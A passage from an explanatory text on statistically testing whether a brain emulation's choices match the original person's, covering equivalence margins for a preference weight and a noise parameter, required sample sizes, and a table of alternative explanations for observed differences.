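This is the estimated variation in the preference itself. With that much variation, the true values of w in two sessions would differ by less than about 0.08 in 95% of cases, so 0.08 is a reasonable margin. If the analyst skipped the subtraction, the margin would be 0.14. Short and careless baseline sessions would then widen the margin and make the emulation easier to approve.

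For the noisier emulation with 100 repeats per offer, the 90% interval for the change in w runs from −0.06 to 0.06, inside the equivalence margin. With 20 repeats, it runs from −0.13 to 0.13, so the analyst could not call the weights equivalent even though the two estimates of w are identical.

The makers can set a margin for θ in the same way, using ratios. Suppose they use the person's sessions to set a margin of 0.75 to 1.33. The noisier emulation's interval of 0.36 to 0.70 is entirely outside this margin, so the analyst can report a changed θ and an equivalent w.

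Five sessions give only a rough idea of the person's variation. The estimates in the example are compatible with no real movement in w, or with several times as much as the calculation found. The makers could therefore ask the person, before the scan, to set an upper limit on the margin. A margin of 0.08 allows the indifference point to move from 8 to anywhere between 6.9 and 9.5, and the person can judge that range more easily than a range of w.

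Splitting a single session in half can't replace running several sessions, because it can't show how much a person changes from day to day. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi fitted the odd and even questions of the Berkeley experiment separately. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.82 for curvature, 0.92 for disappointment aversion and 0.75 for noise, but only 18 people had usable fits for both halves. A correlation also shows only whether people keep the same positions relative to one another. It doesn't measure how far any one person's estimates move.

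Showing that the person and the emulation match takes more data than the examples so far might suggest. If nothing has changed, each must give about 270 answers, at the three offers used here, for an 80% chance of confirming that their values of w are within 0.08 of each other. Confirming the same for θ, within the margin above, takes about 820 answers each. Even with unlimited answers from the emulation, the person would still need to give about half as many as in each case above. A full simulation of the planned test, as in a parameter recovery check, would give more reliable figures for a particular design.

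### Reading the result

Even a clear result shows only which fitted number changed. Either a missing connection or the experience of waking up without a body could lower w, and the two could produce identical choices. The fit also can't show whether a change is acceptable. A fall from 0.50 to 0.45 might not matter to someone who rarely gives, but might matter a great deal to someone who wanted the emulation to run their charity.

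The table lists some likely results. For each, it gives a first interpretation, an alternative explanation, and a test that might help tell the two apart. The interpretations for emulations are inferences from the evidence on people and simulated choosers.

| Result | First reading | Rival explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference point has shifted, noise is equal | The emulation values the stranger's gain differently | It leans towards one answer before seeing the offer, or misperceives the amounts | Compare the times for giving and keeping; write the same amounts as sums |
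| Indifference point is equal, noise is higher | It chooses less reliably | It cares less about everything, or its preference moves between sessions | Raise the stakes; fit each session separately |
| Formula fits worse, but choices are highly consistent | It follows a rule the formula lacks | The budgets were too weak to reveal inconsistency, or each repeat used the same random seed | Predict new kinds of offer; score random choosers; change the seed |
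| Choices are slower | It processes the options less well | The makers measured the wrong clock, or the interface added a delay | Count simulated time; test its reaction to a light |
| Choices are faster | It is less cautious | It remembers the person's answers, or the interface is quicker | Ask new questions; test its reaction to a light |
| Noise is lower than the person's | It has lost some of the person's variability | It has stopped mixing its answers on purpose, or the formula suits it better | Offer a coin flip at a small cost; try other formulas |
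| Preference and noise both differ | Two things have changed | One fault, such as imprecise perception, has moved both numbers | Use losses as well as gains; refit with another noise model |
| Interval crosses the edge of the margin | No verdict | The change may be real or absent | Collect more answers, if the baseline allows it |

Lower noise is still a mismatch by the standard of Linssen and Koene, although makers would be most tempted to accept it. A margin for θ must therefore have an upper limit as well as a lower one. A test that checked only for an increase in noise would approve an emulation with θ = 3, which gives more than 99% of the time at b = 12, whereas the person gave 88% of the time.

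If estimated risk aversion and dispersion both differ between the baseline and the emulation, the makers should be cautious about reporting two separate faults. In the four studies that Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi combined, average fitted dispersion was 0.281 among the quarter of people with the lowest estimated risk aversion and 0.074 among the quarter with the highest, even after the correction for curvature. More risk-averse people may choose more precisely, but the two estimates come from the same fit and may not be independent. If both differences remain under several noise models, they are more likely to be separate.

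Checks that don't rely on the fitted model, such as the GARP test on pooled budget choices, can also strengthen an interpretation. If their results conflict with the fit, the makers should report the conflict instead of choosing the result they prefer.

Some comparisons will always be inconclusive. Suppose the person answered each of the three offers 20 times and the scan then destroyed the brain. The baseline θ is 1.0, with a 90% interval of roughly 0.65 to 1.53. The emulation answers thousands of times, and its θ settles at 0.8. The ratio could be anywhere from 0.52 to 1.22, a range that includes both no change and a loss of almost half the person's precision. More answers from the emulation would hardly narrow it. Unless the makers also recorded the person's response times or kept results from other tests, they would have to report that they don't know whether the emulation is noisier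 than the person was.
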